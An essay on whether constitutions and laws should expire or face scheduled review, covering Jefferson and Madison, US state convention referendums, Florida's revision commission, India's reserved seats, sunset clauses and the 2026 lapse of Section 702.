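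Víctor Muñiz-Fraticelli defends lasting constitutions in *The Problem of a Perpetual Constitution* (2009). He argues, roughly, that people can treat other generations justly only if they have institutions that outlast them. In a pension scheme, for example, workers support the retired and expect later workers to support them in turn. If the scheme lapsed on a fixed date, a worker of forty would have good reason to resent paying into it as the date approached. Restricting what the living can do to one another's pensions may also protect people too young to vote.

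The political theorist Stephen Holmes argued in 1988 that a people cannot decide anything together democratically without rules about who may vote and how to count the votes. Inheriting such rules limits a generation, but it also saves it from having to settle them before doing anything else. This is a good argument for having some rules, but it doesn't show that these particular rules should be hard to change.

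In *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts*, Jörg Tremmel (2017) distinguishes two complaints about old constitutions. The living may lack sovereignty, because they can't change the rules. They may also be worse off, because the rules no longer suit their circumstances. He proposes constitutional conventions at regular intervals.

These complaints call for different timetables. If the problem is sovereignty, the interval should depend on how fast one set of adults replaces another, and should grow as people live longer. If the problem is outdated rules, it should depend on how fast the world changes, so a country could need a new constitution after ten years even if hardly anyone had died.

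### Expiry or compulsory review

Most objections to expiry apply less strongly to a compulsory review, such as Michigan's vote every 16 years, because the old constitution stays in force until people approve another.

| Objection | Against expiry | Against compulsory review |
|---|---|---|
| Interregnum | Serious, since a deadlock could leave no lawful government | Largely fails, since a deadlock leaves the old constitution in force |
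| Insecure property | Serious, especially if ordinary laws lapse too | Weaker, since rights last unless the review changes them |
| Debts for lasting benefits | Serious, since lenders won't lend beyond the term | Mostly fails, unless the review can cancel debts |
| New factions and loss of respect | Applies in full | Still applies, though less is at stake |
| Overlapping generations | Removes the claim that the date is natural | Does little harm, since any regular date gives people a say |
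| Tacit assent | Makes expiry unnecessary, if silence really counts as consent | Helps the case for review, since silence means more when people have had a chance to object |

A whole constitution should not expire on a schedule, because each expiry would risk leaving the country without a lawful government. Only an enormous gain from a fresh choice could justify that risk, and a review offers much of the same gain. Madison's objections about debts and property are similarly strong against letting all laws lapse at once, but much weaker against an end date on a single statute, which legislators can replace without reopening everything else.

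But compulsory review also gives up much of what Jefferson wanted. A minority that could have blocked a repeal can keep the constitution in force by making the review fail, whereas under expiry it would have to win a renewal. Madison's fear of deadlock and Jefferson's hope of overcoming that minority both depend on what happens when the sides can't agree.

A compromise would be to let only the constitution's special protection from amendment expire. After 29 years, say, the text would stay in force as ordinary law, which the legislature could amend by a simple majority until voters ratified it again. Courts, elections and property rights would continue without a gap, and a small minority could no longer block every change. But a simple majority could also abolish freedom of religion or postpone the next election. Some protections might have to be exempt, and people who benefit from the old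 rules would try to get their own privileges exempted too.

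## What happens when a constitution must be reviewed on a schedule?

Pennsylvania scheduled reviews of its constitution thirteen years before Jefferson wrote to Madison. Under the constitution of 1776, voters were to elect a Council of Censors every seven years, two from each county and two from the city of Philadelphia. The censors' main job was to decide whether the legislature and the executive had kept to the constitution. For a year, they could summon witnesses, censure officials, order impeachments and recommend the repeal of laws. If two thirds of them thought an amendment was absolutely necessary, they could call a convention.

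The first censors met in November 1783. A majority wanted a convention, partly to add a second chamber to the legislature, but fell short of the two thirds required to call one. By the next summer, defenders of the constitution had gained the majority and dropped the idea. Pennsylvania never elected a second council of censors. In 1789 the legislature called a convention itself, and the constitution of 1790 left out the censors.

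In Federalist 50, Madison used the record of Pennsylvania's Council of Censors to argue against constitutional reviews at fixed dates. Several censors had held high office during the seven years under review, so they were judging measures they had supported or opposed. They split into two parties, and the same members voted against each other even on minor questions. As far as Madison knew, their constitutional rulings never changed what the legislature did. He expected the objection that Pennsylvania had been unusually divided, but he doubted it would be less divided seven years later.

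He also thought that no interval would work well. A review held soon after the events gets caught up in the quarrels it is supposed to judge. If the review comes ten, fifteen or twenty years later, the prospect of it won't restrain a legislature set on immediate gain, and by then the abuse may be too well established to remove.

Pennsylvania elected only one council, at the end of a war and while the state was bitterly divided, so its experience is weak evidence. Vermont adopted a similar council in 1777 and kept it until 1870. Its censors called several conventions, one of which added a senate in 1836. But Madison's point about intervals doesn't depend on Pennsylvania's experience, and the states that now schedule a vote on their constitutions hold one every ten to twenty years.

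### The convention referendum

In these states, voters decide whether to hold a review. New Hampshire adopted the first periodic convention referendum in 1792. *Periodic Constitutional Convention Referendums*, Snider's (2026) summary of his book on the subject, traces the modern form to New York in 1846. The legislature there could also propose amendments, and the referendum let voters bypass it. Fourteen states, home to about a quarter of Americans, now have such a provision. None of these provisions came from a legislature, since conventions wrote thirteen and a voter initiative produced Missouri's.

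The three votes, on calling a convention, choosing delegates and accepting their proposals, can take years, and the process can fail at several points. In some states the legislature must first pass a law to set up the convention. Michigan would have elected one delegate for each of its 110 state House and 38 state Senate seats, according to Lupher in *Should Michigan Voters Call a Constitutional Convention in 2026*. Voters in New York and Maryland rejected the proposals of conventions held in the late 1960s.

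Voters in Michigan, New York, Maryland and Hawaii called conventions in the 1960s, the last three after the Supreme Court had made states redraw unequal legislative districts. The table shows the votes under periodic provisions since 1970, including reruns in Alaska and Hawaii. An asterisk marks a vote that led to a convention. Most of the percentages come from the counts in *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present* on concon.info, a website that Snider edits.

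| State | Interval | Share voting yes | Next vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 10 years | 1970: 50% (voided); 1972: 35%; 1982: 37%; 1992: 37%; 2002: 28%; 2012: 33%; 2022: 30% | 2032 |
| Connecticut | 20 years | 1986: 35%; 2008: 41% | 2028 |
| Hawaii | 10 years | 1976: 74%*; 1986: 44%; 1996: 51%; 1998: 37%; 2008: 35%; 2018: 26% | 2028 |
| Illinois | 20 years | 1988: 25%; 2008: 33% | 2028 |
| Iowa | 10 years | 1970: 49%; 1980: 39%; 1990: 27%; 2000: 33%; 2010: 33%; 2020: 30% | 2030 |
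| Maryland | 20 years | 1970: 44%; 1990: 41%; 2010: 54% | 2030 |
| Michigan | 16 years | 1978: 23%; 1994: 28%; 2010: 33%; 2026: 24% (early count) | 2042 |
| Missouri | 20 years | 1982: 30%; 2002: 35%; 2022: 32% | 2042 |
| Montana | 20 years | 1990: 18%; 2010: 41% | 2030 |
| New Hampshire | 10 years | 1972: 57%*; 1982: 52%*; 1992: 49%; 2002: 49%; 2012: 36%; 2022: 34% | 2032 |
| New York | 20 years | 1977: 40%; 1997: 37%; 2017: 17% | 2037 |
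| Ohio | 20 years | 1972: 38%; 1992: 39%; 2012: 32% | 2032 |
| Oklahoma | 20 years | 1970: 24% | Overdue since 1990 |
| Rhode Island | 10 years | 1984: 54%*; 1994: 41%; 2004: 48%; 2014: 45%; 2024: 38% | 2034 |

Rhode Island's 1984 vote was the last to produce a convention, which sent 14 amendments to voters in 1986, according to Ballotpedia's *Convention-referred constitutional amendment*. Voters approved eight, including one that set up an ethics commission, and rejected an anti-abortion amendment. In 2024, they rejected another convention by 287,906 votes to 173,459, according to the official count in State of Rhode Island's *2024 General Election* (2024).

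The states in the table have held 38 votes since 1984, and none led to a convention. New Hampshire came closest to a clear yes in 2002, when the no side won by 6,321 votes.

Michigan's November 2026 vote against a convention became official on 23 November, when state canvassers certified the election results (WKAR, *Michigan certifies November election results after record-breaking turnout*, 2026). More than 4.8 million people voted in the election, a record for a midterm (CBS News, *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifiy midterm electon results*, 2026).

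### When officials don't cooperate

Iowans voted for a convention in 1920, but the legislature refused to pass the law needed to set it up. *Periodic Constitutional Convention Comparative Information*, from concon.info, dates the vote to 1922, but Iowa has asked voters every ten years since 1870 whether to hold a convention, so 1920 is almost certainly right. The United Nations likewise never held the review conference that its Charter allows.

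Hawaii and Maryland, like Michigan before 1960, required a majority to call a convention without making clear which voters counted toward it. In Hawaii in 1996, 163,869 people voted yes and 160,153 voted no. Officials then included blank ballots in the total, so the yes votes had to outnumber the no votes and the blanks together. The yes side led by 3,716 votes, but more people than that had skipped the question, so the proposal failed. Hawaii asked again two years later, and the yes side lost badly.

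In Maryland in 2010, the yes side led by 146,011 votes but lost under the same kind of rule. Snider says that the legislature exploited the vague wording and that the courts treated the matter as a political question, which left the legislature's reading in place.

Oklahoma's constitution requires the state to ask voters at least once every twenty years whether to hold a constitutional convention, but officials have not done so since 1970. Tulsa Today's *Who Rewrites OK'S Constitution?* (2026) recounts that the legislature asked voters to remove the requirement in 1994, and that it continued to ignore the requirement after they refused.

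In 2026 the Oklahoma House passed a proposal to ask voters whether to hold a constitutional convention, but it failed in the Senate. The Senate's leader said the House would have had more than twice as many delegates as the Senate, according to KGOU's *Stitt calls on Oklahoma voters to decide*. Governor Kevin Stitt then ordered a special election for 6 April 2027. The attorney general's office called the order "wholly inconsistent with the Oklahoma Constitution", according to OU Daily's *Current, former attorneys general say Stitt constitutional convention measure is illegal*. It said the legislature must pass a measure before such a question can go to voters.

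By 8 September, Mark McBride, a former Republican state representative, had sued Stitt over the order (Ramos, 2026, *Former state lawmaker sues Stitt over call for Oklahoma constitutional convention*). A week later, Tulsa Today still called it uncertain whether the question would reach the ballot.

Even if Stitt wins, voters may not get quite what the constitution provides for. His question is whether legislators should hold the convention, according to OU Daily, so a yes vote could give the job to the people whom scheduled review was meant to bypass. Andy Fugate, a Democratic state representative, said Stitt should instead ask a court to make the legislature put the question to a vote. That seems the more natural remedy, but it depends on judges being willing to order a legislature to act, and Maryland's judges were unwilling to do so.

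### Why do voters say no?

Evasion explains only a few of the failures. In 36 of the 38 votes since 1984, more people voted no than yes.

Snider blames organised opposition. When a convention meets, legislators lose control over which amendments reach the voters. Business groups and unions that have spent years building influence in the legislature would have to deal with delegates who never face re-election. Smaller groups depend on these organisations' support for other causes, so they join the opposition or keep quiet. In Alaska in 2022, the no side outspent the yes side by almost 80 to 1. In Michigan, labour, business and issue groups spent nearly $3 million against the convention, according to House (2026), in *Michigan elections*. That is about 60 cents for each person who voted in the election.

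A fixed schedule also helps opponents. They know the date of every vote decades ahead, much as Hillel's lenders knew the year of release, so they can have money ready. Snider thinks heavy spending in one state also discourages yes campaigns elsewhere.

But the money may not have changed many votes. In Alaska, 30% voted yes in 2022, compared with 33% in 2012 and 28% in 2002. Unless the earlier campaigns were just as lopsided, the spending made little difference. Snider's account is also hard to test, because he sets aside the reasons opponents give and infers their motives from their interests. A union that sincerely feared for its members' rights would run much the same campaign as one that wanted to protect its lobbyists.

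Some of the fears are reasonable. Michigan's opponents warned that a convention could undo the state's 2022 amendment protecting abortion, and one Oklahoma senator who wants a convention also wants the constitution to ban abortion. Voters would have to approve any such change, which gives some protection to a right that most of them support, but less to the rights of a minority. Voters could still repeal a popular right if the delegates combined its repeal with a large tax cut in a single proposal.

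Easier ways of amending a constitution also reduce the need for a convention. Until 1964, New Hampshire could amend its constitution only through a convention, and it held ten in the twentieth century. Once the legislature could propose amendments too, support for conventions gradually fell, from 57% in 1972 to 34% in 2022. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because support also fell steeply in Hawaii and New York over roughly the same period.

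Citizens' initiatives seem to matter less. Illinois, Michigan, Missouri, Montana and Ohio let citizens propose at least some constitutional amendments by petition. In the latest convention votes, an average of 33% voted yes in these states, compared with 34% in the eight other states that still hold such votes. If voters were rejecting conventions because they could use initiatives instead, the gap would probably be larger.

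Some people probably voted no because they were satisfied with the existing constitution. But Michigan's voters were open to other changes. On the day they rejected the convention, they approved limits on political donations from utilities and government contractors, with 82% in favour in WKAR's early count. They could read the text of that measure before they voted, but they couldn't know what a convention would propose.

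Other voters may not have a firm view. Alaska's 1970 ballot introduced the question with the words "As required by the Constitution", and a narrow majority voted yes. The state's supreme court threw out the result because the wording could make people think a convention was compulsory. Two years later, only 35% voted yes.

The political scientist John Dinan, quoted in Ballotpedia's *Mandatory vote about holding a statewide constitutional convention*, worries that an automatic question can reach the ballot with little public discussion. When a legislature proposes a convention, officials and the press have usually debated it first. He still sees a case for automatic questions because, in the contemporary era, they have produced more conventions with elected delegates and an unlimited agenda than legislatures have called. Such conventions can also examine the combined effect of amendments that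 voters approved one at a time.

Conventions have also become rare in states without a scheduled vote. Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *A Brief Michigan Constitutional History* (2026) counts 11 states that revised their constitutions between 1948 and 1975, and only two since, Georgia and Rhode Island. The referendum therefore cannot be the only cause. Snider mentions several others, including more career politicians, stronger interest groups and growing distrust among Americans. Distrust makes people reluctant to let their neighbours rewrite the constitution.

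Snider's best argument for keeping the device is that legislators have a conflict of interest over their own powers. They benefit from gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one side, so they are unlikely to propose a serious ban on it. Voters can also bypass legislators through initiatives, but only in some states. A convention would also debate proposals in public and let any delegate make one, whereas initiatives give more control to groups that can organise and pay for them. These are good reasons to ask voters the question, but after 38 failures in a row, few legislators can feel very threatened by it.

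### Florida's commission

Florida reviews its constitution without first holding a vote on whether to do so. Its 1968 constitution set up a Constitution Revision Commission, which first met in 1977 and now meets every twenty years. The commission holds hearings and puts its proposals to voters without going through the legislature. Voters rejected all eight proposals in 1978 but accepted eight of nine in 1998. In 2018 they accepted all seven, even though each now needed 60% of the vote.

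Florida's reviews have changed the state's constitution 15 times since Rhode Island's convention, while referendums on whether to call a convention have led to no changes. This is probably partly because Floridians vote on finished proposals.

The drawback is that politicians choose most of the reviewers. The governor appoints 15 of the 37 members, the leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint nine each, the chief justice appoints three, and the attorney general has the last seat. A commission chosen this way is unlikely to take much power from the people who appointed it. The commission can also combine unrelated changes in one proposal. A 2018 proposal banned both offshore oil drilling in state waters and vaping in indoor workplaces, so voters had to accept both or neither.

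Florida's legislature still asked voters in 2022 to abolish the commission, which proposes constitutional amendments. About 54% agreed, but amending the state constitution requires 60%, so the commission survived.

### India's expiring seats

India's constitution reserves seats in the national and state legislatures for the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that had long suffered discrimination and exclusion. These reservations end unless Parliament renews them. Article 334 originally set them to expire ten years after the constitution took effect in 1950. Parliament has extended them seven times, for ten years each time, and they now run until January 2030.

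An extension needs a two-thirds majority of the members voting in each house. If all 543 elected members of the lower house voted, 182 of them could let the reservations lapse by voting no, but that many have never opposed an extension. Of the 543 seats, 131 are reserved, and every large party holds some of them. A party that opposed an extension would vote against its own members and offend about a quarter of the population.

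The repeated extensions don't necessarily mean the time limit failed. Parliament may have renewed the seats because discrimination continued, and a limit that makes Parliament decide again every ten years has partly served its purpose. But if every party expects to lose votes by opposing an extension, the decision is a formality.

The default mattered more for a group with few votes. Article 334 also covered the nomination of Anglo-Indians, a small community of mixed British and Indian descent, to up to two seats in the lower house and to some state assemblies. In 2019 Parliament left these nominations out of the extension, so they ended in January 2020 without anyone having to win a vote to abolish them.

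### How long constitutions last

Most constitutions end without a schedule requiring it. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimate that half of the national constitutions written since 1789 last no more than about 19 years, the lifespan Jefferson proposed, and that only about one in five lasts 50 years.

Coups, lost wars and other upheavals bring down many constitutions, but the researchers found that design matters too. Constitutions tend to last longer if a wide range of groups helped make them, if they are fairly easy to amend, and if they are detailed. The researchers argue that people who can adjust a constitution have less reason to replace it, and that working out the details makes the parties settle more of their differences at the start. Existing stability may explain part of the pattern, because stable countries may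 find it easier to write inclusive and detailed constitutions.

By these estimates, a country that scheduled its first convention referendum for the twentieth year would have about an even chance of losing its constitution before the vote. The schedule matters more where constitutions last, as Michigan's has since 1963. Voters in those places are also the most likely to have other ways of changing the rules and something they fear losing.

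## Do laws with an expiry date expire?

A deadlock keeps an old constitution in force but ends a law with a sunset clause, so by simple arithmetic few such laws should survive. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each independently favour a law with probability 0.6. A permanent law is repealed only if all three oppose it, so it survives about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³), while an expiring law is renewed only if all three favour it, which happens about 22% of the time (0.6³).

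The gap widens with repetition. After five such rounds, the permanent law would still be in force 72% of the time, and the expiring law about one time in 2,100.

In practice, Congress usually extends the dozens of temporary tax breaks in the American tax code, which is why they are known as extenders. In *Lasting Legislation* (2011), Rebecca Kysar, a law professor, cites a 2003 count that found only one extender had expired in 25 years. Congress has been a little stricter since, but only five of the 21 extenders due to end in 2008 did.

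### Why renewal is so common

Party ties link the three bodies, but even if they always agreed, both kinds of law would survive only 60% of the time, well below the extenders' renewal rate. Three independent bodies would each have to favour renewal about 97% of the time to renew nine laws in ten. Legislators must therefore be much more willing to keep a law than they would be to pass it as a new one.

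Part of the explanation is that people who benefit from a law organise to defend it. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers became reluctant to cover terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to bear part of their losses for three years. Gersen points out that the market in which insurers insure themselves had already recovered significantly by then. But property owners and insurers had come to rely on the scheme, and Congress has renewed it four times, most recently until the end of 2027.

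Congress also renews laws in bundles. Forty-one extenders were due to expire in 2007. If the leadership put them all in one bill, a senator who wanted to vote against one she thought wasteful would also have to vote against the other forty, including some that employers in her state depended on.

The consequences of a lapse also matter, and they depend on what would replace the law. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the renewal process and concludes that a temporary law's fate depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply without it, rather than on the law's own merits. American farm law is an extreme case. If Congress lets the current programmes lapse, price supports from 1938 and 1949 eventually come back, and the government would have to buy milk at far above the market price. In the winter of 2012–13, forecasts that milk would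 roughly double in price gave even legislators who disliked the farm law good reason to vote for it, and helped persuade Congress to extend it.

### The case for a deadline

Gersen's main argument for temporary laws is that legislators know more when they vote on renewing a law than when they first passed it. This matters most with a new danger, such as terrorism in 2001, when the public is frightened and nobody has good data. People tend to overestimate a risk that has recently caused deaths. Politicians can't easily tell frightened voters to wait, but they can pass a law that lasts three years and reconsider it when people are calmer.

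He also expects lobbyists to be more honest about temporary laws. An industry that exaggerates its costs to win a permanent exemption may never have to make its case again. If the exemption lasts three years, the industry will have to return to the same committee to renew it, and the committee can check its earlier claims against three years of accounts.

But legislators can ignore what they learn. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. It did let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Gersen finds examples of careful review and examples of renewal with only the date changed, sometimes for the same statute in different years.

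Temporary laws can also make poor experiments, because people behave differently when they know a law will end. If Congress suspends the tax on capital gains for two years, investors will rush to sell before the suspension ends, and the policy will look more powerful than a permanent cut would be. If Congress requires factories to install expensive filters for two years, some owners will stall and hope the rule lapses, so the policy will look weaker than it is. Congress might then keep the first law and drop the second, when it should have done the opposite.

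Deadlines do at least get laws onto the agenda. In 1992, expiring statutes significantly limited the choice of work for about 56% of congressional committee chairs. Gersen sees this as a shift of power from future legislators to present ones, who decide what their successors must discuss. Kysar objects to this effect because committees have less time for new laws when they must renew old ones.

### The case against

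Kysar's strongest objection is that end dates hide costs. Suppose Congress limits the cost of a tax cut to $1 trillion over ten years. A permanent cut could be worth $100 billion a year, but one that ends after five years could be worth $200 billion a year. Congress can then renew it for another five years and measure the cost against a forecast in which the cut already continues, so the renewal is recorded as costing nothing. The Treasury loses $2 trillion over the decade, but the official figures show only $1 trillion.

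In 2003, centrist senators insisted that a package of tax cuts cost no more than $350 billion, and Republicans used end dates to fit deeper cuts under the limit. They used end dates again in 2017. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) reports that the projected cost of that year's tax law was $1.5 trillion over ten years, but would have been $2.2 trillion without its sunsets. Most of the cuts for individuals were due to end in December 2025. That summer Congress made most of them permanent, and Senate Republicans lowered the official cost by about $3.8 trillion by measuring it from a baseline that assumed the cuts would continue.

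Kysar's other main argument is that temporary tax breaks lead to more lobbying than permanent ones, because an industry has to return to Congress before each deadline, and legislators can collect donations each time. The tax credit for research was temporary for more than thirty years, and Congress often renewed it for a single year, sometimes after it had lapsed. A firm planning a five-year project could not count on the credit, and retroactive renewals paid firms for research they had already done.

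Gersen replies that an industry will pay less for a law that lasts a year than for one that lasts indefinitely, so the total it pays may be no higher. He also suggests that the lower price lets smaller groups compete, though he admits that this could increase the waste. Kysar's account seems more accurate for the research credit, because the firms wanted it made permanent and Congress had no obvious policy reason to keep refusing.

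She would still allow sunsets in emergencies and experiments, where the budget motive is weaker. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars*, find her case compelling for taxes but think she applies it too broadly. That seems fair, because an end date on a police power saves no money in the official accounts, and a legislator who adds one probably has another reason.

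### A deadline as a bargaining weapon

Legislators can also bargain over what they get in return for a yes vote, which the arithmetic at the start of the section leaves out. Suppose two parties must agree on a budget. A network of clinics is worth 30 to the opposition and 20 to the party in government, which also wants a tax break that would leave the opposition 25 worse off. If the clinics stay open by default, the opposition refuses the tax break. If their funding is about to lapse, the government can offer the clinics and the tax break together or nothing. The opposition accepts, because the package leaves it with 5 (30 minus 25) and refusing leaves it with nothing.

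In a 2014 model by the economists Renee Bowen, Ying Chen and Hülya Eraslan, two parties repeatedly divide a fixed budget between a public good and payments to their own supporters. One party proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, the default applies. When spending on the public good lapses each year, the responding party gets little by refusing, so the proposer can give less to the public good and more to its own supporters. When the spending continues until both parties agree to change it, the responder is in a stronger bargaining position. The party in power also has a reason to spend more on the public good, because the spending will continue after it loses office.

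In the model, lasting programmes lead to more public spending. Judged in advance, they make both parties better off if the parties are patient, power changes hands often and their tastes don't differ too much. But a default that neither side can easily change has drawbacks when circumstances shift. In a later paper with Jan Zápal, the same economists found that adding some flexibility, such as sunset provisions, can make the outcome efficient when the programme's value changes over time.

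The threat in the clinic example works only if the opposition believes the government would let the clinics close and lose 20 itself. A deadline therefore helps whichever side minds the lapse less, which needn't be the side in power.

In 2017, the Texas board that licenses doctors was due for renewal, along with several smaller boards. Dan Patrick, who presided over the state Senate, held back the bill that would have renewed them to press for a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. Nobody in the dispute wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors. The governor had to call a special session, and legislators renewed the boards. Patrick's threat had won the bathroom bill another attempt in that session, but it did not pass.

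### Do sunsets help laws pass?

Legislators often add an end date to win over opponents, who get a second chance to defeat the law later. Underhill and Ayres tested whether this works on ordinary people. They showed each of 1,639 American adults one of 18 versions of a proposed law. Each version dealt with either drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for those on low incomes, and had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant. It had either no end date, an ordinary sunset, or a sunset that depended on an evaluation of the law's results.

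The sunsets did not raise support overall, but they made liberals more willing to support conservative laws and more inclined to think the sponsors meant well. Conservatives became slightly more charitable towards liberal sponsors but no more willing to support their laws. If legislators respond the same way, frequent use of sunsets would gradually make the law more conservative.

That is far from certain. Nobody in the experiment could demand anything in return for a vote, and the survey took place in the autumn of 2019, under a Republican president. Liberals may also have cared more about overdoses and Medicaid, and so preferred a conservative attempt to none. In an earlier study of Congress, Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel found that bills with sunsets were more likely to pass. Both results could be true, since legislators may reserve sunsets for bills on which they are already close to a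 deal.

### What happened in the states

The idea of giving whole agencies an expiry date goes back at least to William O. Douglas, who helped run the Securities and Exchange Commission in the 1930s. He repeatedly told President Roosevelt to abolish each new agency within ten years of creating it, before it became a prisoner of its own bureaucracy. Colorado passed the first broad sunset law in 1976, and 35 states had one by the early 1980s. These laws required a review before each agency's end date.

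The early results were disappointing. Kysar cites a 1978 news report that Colorado had spent $212,000 on its reviews and saved $6,810 by closing three small agencies. She writes that most states eventually abandoned their broad sunset laws. Many kept narrower reviews. A table by the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre in Virginia, lists 33 states with some form of sunset review in 2010, ten of which had a comprehensive one.

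The number of agencies closed may understate the effect of sunset reviews. An agency that expects a hearing next year may answer legislators' letters more promptly this year. Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes the reviews as a bargaining tool that lets a legislature credibly threaten an agency and gain influence over its agenda while reducing the governor's.

Texas has taken this further than most. Since 1977 a commission of ten legislators and two members of the public has reviewed agencies, usually every twelve years, with a permanent staff to do the research. By its own count, the state has closed about forty agencies and merged about fifty others. But even there, a lapse doesn't always take effect. In 2019 the commission wanted to move the licensing of plumbers to a larger agency. Legislators rejected the plan, which left the plumbing board without a law to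 continue it. Governor Greg Abbott then used emergency powers to keep the board running until 2021, citing the recovery from a hurricane two years earlier.

Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt (2025) claim far larger benefits. They compared states that adopted sunset laws with states that had not, using data from 1963 to 2022. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that real GDP per person rose by about 27%, or $9,000, within ten years of adoption. Most of the gain came in the first five years, which he attributes to legislatures clearing out a backlog of low-value agencies.

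This is very hard to believe. An extra 27% over ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year, which would roughly double a typical American state's growth rate. Colorado saved only $6,810 by closing agencies, and savings on that scale could not explain such growth. Reviews could help the economy in other ways, such as by removing licences that keep people out of a trade, but hardly by this much. Most states also adopted their laws within about five years of one another, so anything else that happened in those states at the time, such as the opening of Alaska's oil pipeline in 1977, could distort the comparison.

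Quandt reports that the average effect becomes meaningfully smaller when he leaves out states without a good match, and that some groups of states show losses. He is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which promotes sunset laws. That is a reason to wait for someone else to repeat the work, though not to dismiss it. His more modest conclusion, that reviews achieve little unless agencies believe they might close, fits the rest of the evidence much better.

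### The gun ban that lapsed

In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic rifles and of new magazines holding more than ten rounds. The law had a ten-year limit, which Kysar describes as a concession to libertarian concerns. The House approved the ban by 216 votes to 214, so it might not have passed without the time limit.

Congress then considered both repealing the ban and renewing it, and the default outcome held each time. In March 1996, when the ban had eight years left to run, the House voted 239 to 173 to repeal it. The Senate never took up the repeal, and President Bill Clinton would have vetoed it, so the ban survived. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to renew the ban, and President George W. Bush said he would sign a renewal. House leaders never held a vote, and the ban ended that September.

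The House opposed the ban in both 1996 and 2004, but its opposition was enough to end the ban only in 2004. The Senate's support was less solid than its vote for renewal suggests. Senators had attached the renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, and the gun lobby preferred losing the whole bill to accepting it with the ban inside. The Senate then voted the bill down by 90 to 8.

The ban lacked several things that usually keep a temporary law going. Nobody made money from it, whereas gun makers and dealers stood to gain from its end. There was no larger package that the House needed to pass and the ban's supporters could block. Expiry would only restore the law of 1993, which most House members were happy to live with.

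### Emergency powers

Governments often take new powers in a crisis and promise to give them back. In November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, and eight days later Britain had a law that let the police hold terrorism suspects for up to a week without charge. Its title included the words "Temporary Provisions", and its powers were to lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed them. Voting against renewal would have meant taking responsibility for any later attack, and Parliament renewed or replaced the powers for a quarter of a century, until a permanent law took over in 2001.

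An expiry date is also a weak safeguard when the person whose powers would shrink can renew them. Under an American law of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. Every president since Jimmy Carter has extended the emergency Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Congress can vote to end an emergency early, but the president can veto its decision. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and Congress lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

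Some emergency powers do lapse on time. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers expired in March 2022. By then most people had been vaccinated and wanted the restrictions to end. Terrorism doesn't end in the same way, so legislators can always find a reason to keep counterterrorism powers for another year.

### Surveillance powers and Section 702

The Patriot Act of 2001 gave American investigators wide new powers, about half of which were to expire at the end of 2005. After an intense debate and a short extension, Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent in March 2006.

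The remaining deadlines later did some good. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using one of the temporary provisions to collect the phone records of nearly all Americans. When the provision came up for renewal in 2015, opponents let it lapse for a day, and Congress restored it only with a ban on collecting the records in bulk. Without the deadline, supporters of the programme could have blocked reform by doing nothing. But the crucial information came from a leak, not from the review that the deadline was supposed to prompt. The provision lapsed again in March 2020 and Congress has not revived it, although agencies could still use it in investigations that had already begun.

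A bigger dispute concerns Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It allows agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant. According to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners, and the FBI can search these without a warrant. In 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for these searches failed in the House on a tied vote, and Congress renewed the power for just two years, until April 2026.

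As that date approached, Congress passed several short extensions while members argued. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the power for three years, with monthly checks on the FBI's searches but no warrant requirement. The same bill would also have banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up.

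The argument then shifted to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to extend the law unless Trump withdrew the choice. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, with 19 Republicans joining nearly all the Democrats, according to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). The power lapsed the next day. Shutt, in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*, calls the lapse the first missed deadline in nearly two decades.

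Yet the surveillance carried on. A special court approves the programme each year, and an earlier Congress had allowed collection to continue until the court's current approval runs out on 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to hand over messages still risk fines of $250,000 a day. In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the amount collected. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) points out that agencies could still apply for court orders against individual targets, because the rest of the Act doesn't expire.

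This safety net probably explains why Congress let the power lapse. Legislators could vote no in June without fearing blame for an attack in July. It also postponed the real deadline by nine months, and both sides have been bargaining over renewal since. Clayton's confirmation in July removed the Democrats' objection to Pulte, but Trump then said he would oppose a renewal unless it came with his elections bill, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports.

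Democrats won control of both houses in the November elections, which gave people who want a warrant requirement more reason to wait. Jim Himes, who is about to chair the House Intelligence Committee, nevertheless urged Republicans to renew Section 702 before January, warning that the new Congress would pass "a very different 702". Senator Mark Warner thought a renewal could pass this year only as part of a larger bill. According to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*, more than two dozen groups asked congressional leaders to keep it out of the annual defence bill because members would then have no separate vote on warrants. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reported no decision on the defence bill as of 18 November, and Section 702 was still lapsed in early December.

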